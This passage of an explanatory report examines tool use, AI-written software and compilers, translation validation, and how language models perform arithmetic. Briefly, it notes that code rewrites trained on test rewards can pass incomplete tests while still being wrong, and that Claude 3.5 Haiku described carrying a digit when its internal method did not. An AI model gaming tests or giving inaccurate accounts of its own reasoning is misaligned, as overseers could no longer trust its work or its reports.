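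The length failures look a lot like Lin and Xu's second theorem in practice. Opus lost 128 answers to them without tools and only four with tools, though a higher token limit would presumably have narrowed that gap. DeepSeek's results show that a feasible strategy is not enough. Its length failures nearly vanished with tools too, but 57 runs then used up all eight rounds and 27 ended in answers the grader could not read, so its score barely moved.

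Most successful runs took several rounds of writing, running and correcting code. When Pati and colleagues cut the recorded runs off after four rounds, Sonnet's score dropped from 70.5% to 33.7%. This is a pessimistic estimate, since the models didn't know about any limit and might have worked faster if they had.

### When tools add cost without gain

*TIDE-Bench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit from tools on more familiar tasks. It compared eight systems, from small Qwen models to GPT-5.4, with and without tools on six sets of questions. Search raised average accuracy by 26 percentage points on short factual questions, where looking up one fact is often enough. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, search raised accuracy by only four points and added more tokens than on any other set.

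On SQuAD v2, tools lowered average accuracy by seven points. Some of its questions can't be answered from the text provided, and the correct response is to say so. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra passages made these questions harder to recognize.

Python did little for mathematics scores. On average, they fell slightly on two problem sets and hardly changed on the third, although GPT-5.4 dropped from 68.4% to 60.0% on the third. One of the sets consists of school word problems on which most of the systems already scored around 90%, which left little room for improvement. MathConstraint, by contrast, requires long searches, which conventional programs do well and language models do slowly. Tools seem to help when they take over the part of the task that caused the failures. A model that can't identify such cases will make unnecessary calls and sometimes lose accuracy.

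### Checkers in training

Classical software also affects models that never call it. Lin and Xu trained a model in three passes over 10,000 problems, with eight attempts at each problem per pass, which produced about 240,000 answers. That is far too many for people to mark, so training at this scale depends on automatic marking. They trained a text-only model the same way, and although it used no tools when answering, its weights still depended on the automatic marking.

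Karpathy distinguishes between what people can specify and what they can verify. No one can write down a general procedure for fixing bugs, but a compiler and a set of tests can check a repair. A proof checker can confirm a proof that no one knew how to find. Karpathy said that leading labs train their models in huge reinforcement learning environments with automatic rewards, and that this is partly why the models are strongest in mathematics and code. They remain uneven elsewhere. In April, he gave the example of a top model that might advise someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash because it is only 50 metres away.

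The argument gives good reason to think that compilers and proof checkers will survive in AI laboratories, but it is much weaker for finished products, because a model doesn't need the checker from its training in order to run. A network could also do the checking, as when Li and colleagues used a language model to judge the answers in TIDE-Bench. But a judge's mistakes do lasting damage in training, which reinforces any answer the judge accepts. Tests carry a similar risk because a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of them, though a proof checker is much less likely to accept a faulty proof.

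### Exact answers to the wrong question

The most serious weakness of tool use is that a calculator computes whatever expression it receives, even the wrong one. Suppose a price has risen by 10% to £550, and a customer asks what it was before. The answer is 550 ÷ 1.1, or £500. If the model sends 550 × 0.9 instead, the calculator multiplies correctly and returns 495, which is not the original price.

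Something similar probably happened in MathConstraint. Even with tools, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each submitted 44 invalid solutions. A correct solver returns only solutions that satisfy the conditions it receives, so the models probably encoded some conditions wrongly, although other failures may have been guesses after a search ran out of time. Checking the solution with more code helps only if that code doesn't repeat the mistake. Li and colleagues interpret the weak gains in their mathematics results similarly, arguing that code helps only once the model has stated the problem correctly, but they did not test this separately.

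Defenders of tools can reply that these errors are easier to find when the call is written down. A reader can spot the mistake in "550 × 0.9", but can't tell what went wrong from "495" alone. A chain of thought is readable too, but a model's final answer may not follow from it, whereas a calculator's result depends entirely on the call. Zaharia and colleagues recommend recording every step and intermediate output of a compound system, which would preserve the faulty call.

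The reply is convincing for one line of arithmetic but less convincing for long runs of calls. After Lin and Xu added their bonus for early calls, the model made more than 20 calls in a quarter of its attempts at one competition problem. Neither MathConstraint nor TIDE-Bench measured how often a human reviewer would catch a bad call, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

Automatic checking is harder in ordinary use than in MathConstraint. Its grader can reject every invalid solution because the English was written from a formal problem. Users normally start with the English, so someone or something has to translate it into a formal problem, and a solver can't check whether the translation matches what they meant.

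## The case that networks will write software, and whether they will need compilers

Turning a request in English into exact instructions takes effort and can go wrong. If the same request will come up again, it makes sense to do that work once and save the result as a program. In the third view, a language model writes the program, people and machines test it, and from then on it runs on an ordinary processor without the model. Writing it costs money once, while each run costs very little and follows the same instructions. If this is better than using the model every time for most tasks, improved networks will lead to more classical software.

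The same reasoning applies to translating code. *ForTress* (2026) uses a language model to translate Fortran programs into Python, then turns recurring translations into ordinary rules so the model doesn't have to repeat that work for later programs.

### Bun's move to Rust

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and mistakes with memory kept causing leaks and crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of those mistakes before the program can run. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how Anthropic's model Claude translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days. (Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.)

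Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust patterns. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of the model at a time translated all 1,448 files. Two more copies reviewed each change. They saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong. Claude then worked through the compiler errors and failing tests. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they worked on both versions. A full run made more than a million checks.

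The AI bill for rewriting Bun in Rust was about $165,000, less than a cent for each download in a single month. Sumner thinks the job would have taken three engineers a year. Human rewrites also tend to overrun because colleagues keep adding features to the old version. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* gives the example of a nine-month estimate that grows to two years or more.

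The new Bun fixed 128 bugs and ran 2 to 5% faster. It also introduced 19 known faults, which Sumner's team has repaired. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the code inside its brackets always runs. Release versions of a Rust program omit `debug_assert!` and everything inside it. One `debug_assert!` in Bun contained a call that registered a file for live reloading, so live reloading broke for some users of the release version but still worked in the debug version.

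A port is a favourable case for a network. The old program already defined the right behaviour, and someone had already written a million checks, whereas new software usually starts without an existing program to match or checks to pass.

### Faster versions of old routines

Networks can also improve programs that experts have refined for decades. In 2023, Google DeepMind's AlphaDev searched for faster sorting code by treating the writing of assembly, the readable form of machine instructions, as a game. Each move added an instruction, and the score rewarded correct sorting and speed. For lists of three items, it found a routine with 17 instructions, one fewer than the previous best.

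At one point the old routine computed the smallest of three values A, B and C, although an earlier step had already ensured that B was no larger than C. AlphaDev's version saved work by computing only the smaller of A and B, which must be the same number. Such a routine only compares and moves values, so its behaviour depends only on their order. Three values have 13 possible orders, counting ties, so testing all 13 is enough to establish whether the routine works. The maintainers of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, added AlphaDev's routines to their standard C++ library, where the routines run without a neural network.

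AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program. An automatic evaluator scores each version, and the best ones become starting points for the next round. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. It also wrote a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. DeepMind considered the rule's readability a practical advantage because engineers could debug it and predict its behavior.

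### Software without source code

At a staff meeting of his AI company xAI, Elon Musk predicted that by the end of 2026 "you don't even bother doing coding" because AI would directly write the binary, the file of machine instructions that a processor runs. He said AI would produce "a much more efficient binary than can be done by any compiler", according to engrlog's *Why "Skip the Code, Ship the Binary" Is a Category Error*, which cites Reuters. Sina Finance (2026) reported that in August he was still describing this as the next step. With less than a month of the year left, the most prominent examples of AI programming, including the new Bun, are source code that a compiler translates.

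The MIT computer scientist Nir Shavit makes a more careful prediction in *Farewell to human readable code* (MIT CSAIL, 2026). Chess and Go programs first imitated people, then trained against themselves and began to play moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. Shavit expects that coding models, as they train to optimise instead of imitate, will likewise produce constructions that "work well and read terribly". People would study programs by experiment, much as physicists study nature. They would rely on AI tools to establish that the programs are correct and safe, and could always ask the AI that wrote a program to analyse or change it.

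Musk predicts that compilers will not be needed, and Shavit predicts that people will no longer read the code. Either could happen without the other, since a network could write unreadable source code that still goes through a compiler. The chess comparison also leaves out the difficulty of specifying what software should do. A chess program can train against itself indefinitely because the rules decide who has won, but a payroll program has no such rules until someone writes down what it should do.

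A common objection to Musk's version is that binaries aren't portable. A binary for an Intel processor won't run on a phone's ARM chip, while one source program can be compiled for both. Stephen Cass, an editor at IEEE Spectrum, has asked whether programmers will still need high-level languages. But Slashdot's *Will AI Force Source Code to Evolve* quotes him as suggesting that AI write the intermediate code compilers use internally, because "you do want a compile layer too for different architecture". A demonstration called llmtobinary avoids the problem by having an AI write bytes for an imaginary chip, which a conventional program simulates in the browser.

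Debugging and review are harder to do without. Several Slashdot readers objected that no one could inspect such code for security flaws, and one pointed out that reviewing code greatly reduces the testing it needs. In Bun's port, for example, one piece of translated code handed a connection to a software library, which would soon close it and release its memory. But the code also released that memory immediately, so the program would have released it twice. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewing copy of Claude found the mistake by reading the source. Claude is itself a network, so perhaps a future network could find the same mistake in machine code.

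Networks can already turn machine code back into readable code, even guessing variable names that compilation discarded. They also make mistakes, so a reader might approve a program that differs from the one that runs. *Faultless* (2026) addresses this by comparing the network's version with the output of a conventional decompiler, which is harder to read but more reliable. If a check like this works well enough, people could request readable code as they need it.

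### What a compiler guarantees

A compiler is supposed to preserve a program's meaning, but C leaves some cases undefined, such as dividing by zero or adding 1 to the largest signed integer. Compilers take advantage of this. For example, a C compiler may replace the test `x + 1 > x` on signed integers with "true", because the test could fail only if the addition overflowed, and C places no requirements on how a program behaves if that happens.

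The usual definition of a correct translation is therefore refinement. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines it for LLVM. Wherever the old code returns a well-defined value, the new code must return the same value and must not do anything undefined. If the old code's behaviour is completely undefined, the new code may do anything. LLVM also has an intermediate category, with slightly stricter rules, for values such as the result of an overflow.

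Most compilers come with no proof that they meet this standard, but CompCert, a C compiler from the French research institute Inria, has a computer-checked one. The theorem is that if CompCert compiles a program whose behaviour is defined, the machine code has the same observable behaviour. CompCert translates in stages. For each stage, the proof shows that every step of the input program corresponds to steps of the output program that keep the two in matching states. Combining these results proves the theorem for the whole translation.

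CompCert's proof seems to prevent bugs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues fed random programs to many compilers and reported more than 325 bugs. After about six years of processor time, they had found no wrong-code errors in the proved parts of CompCert. But such proofs take a lot of work, and each covers only one source language and one set of tools, as Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026) note in *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*. No one has a comparable proof for a language model.

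Translation validation avoids this problem. In 2000, the computer scientist George Necula proposed checking each translation after the compiler produces it, without proving anything about the compiler. The translator can then be any program, including a neural network. CompCert itself uses this method in one stage, where an unproved program selects which values to keep in the processor's registers and a proved checker accepts or rejects the result.

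### Checking a network's assembly

Suppose a program needs to split an amount in cents between two people:

```
int half(int x) {
    return x / 2;
}
```

A network proposes this assembly for an Intel or AMD processor, where `edi` holds x and `eax` will hold the answer:

```
mov eax, edi     ; copy x
sar eax, 1       ; shift its binary digits one place right
ret              ; return the answer
```

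Shifting binary digits one place to the right halves a number, much as dropping the last digit of a decimal number divides it by ten. This gives the right answer for every positive number, but the shift rounds down, while division in C rounds toward zero. Half of −1 should be 0, but the assembly returns −1. Tests with ordinary prices would pass, and the error would appear only when someone split a refund of an odd number of cents.

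A validator turns both versions into formulas about the 32 binary digits of x. It then asks a solver to find a value of x for which the answers differ. Here the solver returns a counterexample such as −1, and the validator rejects the assembly. The network can use the counterexample to try again:

```
mov eax, edi
shr eax, 31      ; 1 if x is negative, otherwise 0
add eax, edi     ; so this adds 1 to negative numbers only
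sar eax, 1
ret
```

For −3, this adds 1 to get −2 and then halves it to −1, as C does. The solver finds no x for which the versions differ, so the validator accepts. This guarantees that the versions agree on all 4,294,967,296 possible inputs, even though a network wrote the code. If the solver runs out of time, the system can use a conventional compiler's output instead.

The guarantee assumes that the formulas describe C and the processor correctly and that the solver works. It also covers only whether the assembly matches the meaning of the source. If the two people had agreed to round half-cents up, both versions would be wrong, and the validator would still accept the assembly.

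Larger functions are harder to check. Alive2, the leading validator for LLVM, follows a loop for only a fixed number of repetitions, so it can miss a bug that appears later. It may also time out on long or complicated code. Liao and colleagues gave it 30 valid changes without loops, and it confirmed 20. In their own tool, a language model writes a proof and a proof checker verifies it. The tool settled 147 of 148 cases, some of them with loops.

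### Language models as compilers

Early results were poor. *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models from 2024 could turn 20 short C routines, such as matrix multiplication and image resizing, into assembly. The best of the four main models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded in 28% of attempts on an Intel server and 35% on an Apple laptop. Most errors were harmless in that conventional tools could not assemble the code. The four models together produced over 16,000 such errors, compared with 622 wrong results.

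Later in 2025, Fang, Wen and colleagues had models keep notes on the mistakes they had corrected and add the lessons to their own instructions (*QiMeng-NeuComBack*). This raised the share of correct programs for Intel-type processors from 44% to 64%. Of the 16 correct programs, 14 ran faster than versions compiled by Clang, LLVM's C compiler, at its highest common optimisation setting. But the models started from intermediate code that Clang had already produced, so they replaced only the last part of a compiler.

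*The New Compiler Stack* describes LEGO-Compiler, which splits functions into small pieces and translates them one at a time, checking and repairing the translation as it goes. It reached over 99% accuracy, but with optimisation switched off. Even 99% is low for a compiler. If each function had an independent 1% chance of error, a program with a thousand functions would come out entirely right about once in 23,000 attempts. Newer models would surely do better, but a compiler has to translate millions of functions without a mistake.

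Optimisation suits networks better, because a correct version of the program already exists. *SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to rewrite the assembly that the compiler GCC produced, at the same high setting, for C programs from programming contests. The reward was zero if a rewrite failed any test, and otherwise equal to its speedup. After training, 95% of the rewrites passed every test, up from 61%, and the programs ran on average 1.46 times as fast as GCC's versions. That average counts each failed or slower rewrite as no gain, since a user could keep GCC's version.

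This is the kind of training Shavit has in mind, because nothing in the reward favours readable code. It also shows why relying on tests is dangerous. The tests exercised 96% of the lines but only 87% of the branches, the alternative paths a program can take, so a rewrite could pass every test and still be wrong on an untested path. Wei and colleagues chose tests because formal checking has mostly worked only on small programs without loops. They present their method as an addition to safer ones that stay within a compiler's own transformations.

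### Guesses that cost only speed

Many of a compiler's decisions affect a program's speed or size but not its meaning. One is whether to inline a function call, which means replacing the call with a copy of the function's code. Inlining saves the time spent on the call but can make the program larger. It is difficult to predict which choice is better, so compiler writers have relied on rules of thumb.

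MLGO, a framework that Google researchers added to LLVM in 2021, lets a small trained network make such choices. When a network decided what to inline, programs were up to 7% smaller than with LLVM's own size-saving rules. The compiler still performs the inlining, so a bad prediction makes the program larger or slower but doesn't change what it does. Nobody has to prove the network correct, though the code that carries out its decisions still has to be.

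Meta's LLM Compiler, a 2024 family of models, applied the same idea on a larger scale. The models learned from intermediate code and assembly, and one of their tasks was to predict which sequence of LLVM's optimisations would make a program smallest. They could also translate machine code back into intermediate code, but a mistake in that translation could change what the program did.

### A compiler that Claude wrote

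A network can also write a compiler. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler in about 100,000 lines of Rust. He put the cost at just under $20,000 over two weeks. The copies had no internet access. Their compiler can build a working version of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, and it can also build the database SQLite and the game Doom. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

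The agents depended heavily on an existing compiler to find their mistakes. Compiling Linux was one enormous task, so at first all 16 kept hitting the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini then had GCC compile a random selection of the files and the new compiler the rest. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the files the new compiler had compiled. If it failed, recompiling some of those files with GCC narrowed down the cause. This let each agent work on a different bug.

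The new compiler had serious limits. It called GCC for an early stage of starting Linux on Intel-type processors, because the code it generated for that stage took up over 60 KB and the limit was 32 KB. Even with every optimisation on, its code was less efficient than GCC's with every optimisation off. Near the end of the project, repairs and new features often broke things that had worked. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but only partly succeeded. Opus 4.6 is no longer a leading model, so a newer one would probably get further.

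In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner took it as a sign that AI automates implementation, which makes software design and long-term maintenance more important.

The compiler has not been proved correct, but its faults are easier to deal with than a network's. It translates files by fixed rules, so anyone who finds a mistake can reproduce it, fix it and add a test. A language model acting as the compiler has to get each new file right separately. It also has to write out every instruction, and Zhang and colleagues found that some programs for simpler processors became too long for the model to finish.

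### Machine code with its own proof

Musk's prediction is most plausible where each binary comes with its own proof. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou built such a system for smart contracts, small programs that control money on the Ethereum blockchain. An AI agent proves that the machine code matches a specification of what the contract must do. The proof doesn't depend on which compiler produced the code, so in principle a network could have written the code directly. Agents completed proofs for 35 real contracts, and in two cases the work on the specification exposed a known compiler bug.

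The specification looks a lot like source code, however. In their example of a simple token, it differs from the original program by a single check that a number stays in range. For contracts written in Solidity, the usual language, a script drafts the specification from the compiler's analysis of the source. This arrangement can produce a binary without a compiler, but someone still has to write down what the binary should do, in a form that people can read and a checker can use.

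The proofs also take much longer than compiling. Those for the nine contracts with detailed records took between six and 35 hours each. That is reasonable for a contract, because no one can change its code once it is running and a mistake may cost a fortune. Ethereum also limits contracts to 24 KB, whereas Bun's Linux version is 70 MB, nearly three thousand times as large, and its programmers change it constantly.

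## Can a network do exact arithmetic?

When a language model writes a program, an ordinary processor still runs it. To replace the processor, a network would have to do exact calculations itself. Arithmetic is the easiest test of this, because every sum has one right answer and the procedures have been known for centuries. Language models pick up some addition from ordinary text, and researchers have worked out part of what they learn.

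### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and fairly small model, adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. It runs two calculations in parallel. One estimates the sum at roughly 92, and the other finds that the last digit must be 5, because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Later layers combine these results to get 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. This works as long as the estimate is off by less than 5, and the network never has to carry a digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from people's accounts of it, but learned its own method separately.

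Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three other models, with six to eight billion weights. Inside them, a number has a position on several circles, like the hands of a clock, and also on a straight line. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. On a circle with period T, the number a has the coordinates

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

The models appear to add two numbers by adding their angles. To add 36 and 59 on the circle with period 10, where each unit is 36 degrees, the model adds 216° and 324°. The sum is 540°, one full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, and the angles add to 342°, the position of 95. A small error there would give 94 or 96, but positions on the first circle are ten times as far apart, so that circle can determine the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark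 tested this explanation by replacing a model's internal values with values calculated from the circles and the line. The calculated values pushed the model towards the right answer almost as strongly as the original ones.

The three models correctly added 77%, 81% and 98% of the 10,000 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. In principle the method can be exact, since an angle only has to be closer to the right position than to its neighbours. But it works only on numbers that fit into a single token, so adding fifty-digit numbers takes a procedure that works through them piece by piece.

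### Where long sums go wrong

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models from 2025 on 100 addition problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits, asking for only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew, and most of the models already made mistakes at 20 digits. Two kinds of error accounted for 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 63% of GPT-5's.

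One error was misalignment, in which the model added the numbers as if one of them were shifted a few places sideways. This is probably partly because the software that prepares text for GPT-5 splits long numbers from the left into groups of up to three digits, called tokens, so 12345 becomes 123 and 45. GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

The other was a wrong carry in a column that added up to 9 or 10. Such columns are difficult because a model writes its answer from left to right, while carries move from right to left. For example, 44,444 + 55,555 is 99,999, but 44,445 + 55,555 is 100,000. Changing the last digit of the first number changes every digit of the answer, so the model has to follow the carry through all five columns before it writes anything. Bie and colleagues found that the models' errors on such columns were roughly independent,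 so a long sum with more of them was more likely to come out wrong.

A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run Python did far better. It still made some mistakes, either because it didn't run any code or because it miscopied the result.

### Why multiplication is harder

In addition, two digits and a carry meet in each column. In multiplication, many more do. Number the digits of each input from the right, starting at zero, so that 47 has a₀ = 7 and a₁ = 4. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write each digit cₖ of the answer, and each carry rₖ, as

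sₖ = the sum of aᵢ × bⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k

cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10

rₖ = ⌊(sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10⌋

Here "mod 10" keeps only the last digit of the column's total, and the half-brackets drop that digit and keep the rest. The first column has no incoming carry. For 47 × 36, the columns are:

| k | Products in the column | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
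| 1 | 7 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 45 | 4 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The digits, read from the bottom, give 1,692. The tens digit, 9, depends on all four input digits. When both numbers have four digits, the last digit of the answer depends on only two input digits, but the thousands digit, c₃, depends on all eight, because it needs four products and a carry that comes from six more. Researchers call this long-range dependence, because the network must combine information from distant places in the text.

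Bai and colleagues trained a small transformer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, showing it only questions and answers. They wrote the numbers backwards, so carries moved in the same direction as the writing. The model got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of complete answers. It quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, which presumably depends mostly on the leading digits of the inputs. Later it learned the third-lowest digit, but it never learned the four digits between that and the highest. Neither more training nor a model with six times as many layers helped.

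The same small transformer got all 1,000 test problems right when the researchers changed how they trained it. At first, each example included the working, which for 12 × 34 would be 48, then 360, then the running total of 408. After every pass through the data, they deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and the answer remained. By then the network had learned to do the working internally. Its first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer collected the results needed for each digit of the answer.

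The transformer also reached 99% without showing any working when it was trained to predict each column's total, sₖ + rₖ₋₁, as well as the digit. That total contains all the information from earlier columns needed to calculate the next one. So the transformer had been capable of multiplication from the start, but ordinary training had failed to find the weights. Both remedies depended on people who already knew how to multiply, and they covered only four-digit numbers. A thousand correct answers are also consistent with an error rate of up to 0.3%.

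Adding many products at once seems to be a large part of the difficulty in multi-digit multiplication. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained a model with about 10.6 million weights to split problems such as 983 × 43 into parts such as 900 × 40. The model got the parts right and could add two numbers almost perfectly, but it got none of the multi-digit products right when the format required it to add as many as nine parts in a single step.

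Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the long-range dependence in multiplication comes from how people write the digits down, not from the operation itself. Long multiplication on paper uses a grid, and each step involves only neighbouring cells. Wei trained a network with 321 weights to follow local rules like these, and it stayed exact on numbers 683 times as long as those in its training, an extreme case of what is called length generalisation. This suggests that laying the digits out on a grid helps a network more than adding weights does.

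### An outside memory for long numbers

In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) gave networks an external memory. They focused mainly on state space models, which carry a fixed amount of information, called the state, from one token to the next. A transformer can use every earlier token, so each new token takes more computation as the text grows. A state space model needs the same amount of computation for each token, but everything it keeps from earlier tokens has to fit into the state.

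A model with a fixed-size state can't reliably add numbers of every length on its own. Once it has read a question, its response depends only on its state, so it can't reliably give more different answers than it has possible states. A state of b bits has 2ᵇ possible values, while the sum of two n-digit numbers has nearly 2 × 10ⁿ, so for large enough n there are more sums than states. The general theorem covers any task in which the number of answers needed to account for a share α of cases keeps growing with length. Beyond some length, the model's error rate on such a task is at least 1 − α. For sums of random numbers, α can be arbitrarily small, so the error rate approaches 100% as the numbers get longer. A chain of thought doesn't remove the limit, because it passes through the same state, and a single tool call doesn't remove it either.

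This limit may rarely matter in practice. A 1,000-digit number takes only about 3,300 bits, so a state of a million bits could easily hold it. At ordinary lengths, the bigger problem is getting the network to learn a procedure that works the same way at any length.

Malach and colleagues gave models a tool that did no arithmetic but let them place a pointer in the text, move it one token left or right, and read the token there. They trained the models on step-by-step examples of long addition with numbers of up to five digits. Mamba, a state space model, then added 1,000-digit numbers without error, and so did an older kind of network with a fixed-size state. After training on numbers of up to ten digits, Mamba also multiplied 1,000-digit numbers by one- and two-digit numbers with 100% accuracy. A transformer with the same tool and training scored 79% when multiplying 20-digit numbers by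 a single digit, and no more than 5% on longer numbers.

A second theorem states that a model with a fixed-size state can learn any computable task of this kind and stay accurate at every length, given suitable training examples and free use of such a memory. The proof uses a simple learner that matches strings of text, and nobody trains these networks that way. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the results at 1,000 digits, which are success rates on samples.

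### Three cells at a time

*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) replaces the success rate with a guarantee. The system uses a Qwen model with about 0.8 billion weights, plus ten million trained for arithmetic. A conventional program called the runtime draws the problem on a grid of cells. At each step, it gives the network the name of an operation and a picture of three cells. The network returns a digit, a carry and usually the next operation. The runtime writes the results on the grid and moves to the next three cells. The network receives nothing else, not even its own earlier steps.

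This makes the number of possible views finite. In column addition, the carry cell is either blank or 1, and each of the other two cells is blank or contains a digit from 0 to 9. That gives 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 views, however long the numbers are. Long multiplication adds 1,553 views, and subtraction and division add 651, for a total of 2,446.

The product 74,829 × 6,153 takes 56 steps, 14 for each digit of 6,153. The first 14 multiply 74,829 by 3 and leave 224,487 on the sheet as a running total. The next 14 multiply by 5, one column further to the left, and begin like this:

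| Step | Operation | What the three cells show | Digit | Carry | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | multiply | 9 and 5, no carry | 5 | 4 | add |
| 16 | add | 5 and 8, no carry | 3 | 1 | multiply |
| 17 | multiply | 2 and 5, carry 4 | 4 | 1 | add |
| 18 | add | 4 and 4, carry 1 | 9 | 0 | multiply |
| 19 | multiply | 8 and 5, carry 1 | 1 | 4 | add |
| 20 | add | 1 and 4, no carry | 5 | 0 | multiply |

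To multiply 74,829 by 6,153, the network works through a series of small steps. In step 16, it adds the 5 from the previous step to the 8 in the tens column of 224,487, which is the product of 74,829 and 3. By step 33, it has reached the 1 in 6,153 and multiplies the 8 in 74,829 by it. The final answer is 460,422,837. None of the steps depends on how long the numbers are.

The network divides by guessing and correcting. To find the first digit of 4,100 ÷ 59, it divides the leading digits, 41 by 5, and guesses 8. But 8 × 59 is 472, which is more than 410, so the subtraction ends with a borrow left over. The network lowers the guess to 7, which is still too high, and then to 6. If the numbers are suitably scaled beforehand, the first guess is never more than two too high.

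### From a success rate to a certificate

If the network gives the right output for all 2,446 views, then the first step of any calculation is right and leaves the sheet exactly as a perfect calculation would. The next view is therefore also one of the 2,446, so the network gets that right too, and the same reasoning covers every later step. So checking those views is enough to show that the network's part is correct for numbers of any length. Mohsenvand proved this in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The network gave the right output for every view, in a check that took three and a half minutes on a laptop.

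Rounding could still change an answer, so the certificate records a margin for every view. The network gives each possible output a score, and the margin is the correct output's score minus the highest score among the other outputs. The smallest margin, 3.02, was for 5 + 6. If rounding changes every score by less than 1.51, the correct output still has the highest score. When Mohsenvand processed the views in random batches, no score moved by more than 1.09. In a preliminary version, however, compressing the weights to four bits moved some margins from 9.4 to −8.9, making right answers wrong.

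A trained network can have a guarantee, as Sketchpad does with a bound that covers every case. Sah's compiled adder also had such a bound, but Sah calculated its weights from a known procedure instead of training them.

A chain of thought doesn't allow this kind of certificate, because each step also reads the earlier ones, and the number of possible earlier texts is unlimited. Mohsenvand proves that for any finite set of tests, there is a network that passes them all but fails on a longer calculation. In the example, part of the network raises the score of a wrong answer as the text grows, until the network chooses that answer. The proof doesn't show that any particular language model will fail, and it leaves open the possibility of proving a model correct by analysing its weights instead of testing it.

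The guarantee depends on some things outside the network. The runtime checks each view as it goes, but there is no formal proof that it presents only the listed views or that its layouts carry out division and multiplication correctly. The batch tests covered a sample of possible batches. A different graphics processor needs a new certificate, and by default the software rechecks only the 10% of views with the smallest margins.

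### How current models do without tools

Before running the comparison, Mohsenvand registered 220 problems: sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits, and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. Ten other language models tried them on 31 October 2026, most with reasoning at the highest setting and up to 32,768 tokens per answer. There were 20 problems at each length, and these are some of the results:

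| Model | 100-digit sums | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | 20-digit products | All 220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketchpad | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 220 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 207 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 199 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 168 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 121 |

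GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every product right, and every sum of up to 100 digits. Few people ever need to add longer numbers. Older models were much weaker. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) tested several families of models on products given as text, pictures or sound. Accuracy often fell close to zero when the problems were about as hard as multiplying two five-digit numbers. The models recognised the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, so the errors came mainly from the calculation. The two studies used different prompts and settings, but that probably doesn't explain such a large improvement.

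The three strongest models failed only on sums, which is surprising because multiplying two 20-digit numbers by hand takes 400 small multiplications, while a 300-digit sum takes 300 easy additions. Keeping their place among hundreds of digits may be harder for these models than the arithmetic, which would fit the misalignment errors that Bie and colleagues found.

Most of Gemini's 13 errors came from running out of tokens, which a user would notice. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 gave seven wrong answers between them, all complete and well within the token limit, with between one and 637 wrong digits. Nothing about GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers set them apart from its right ones.

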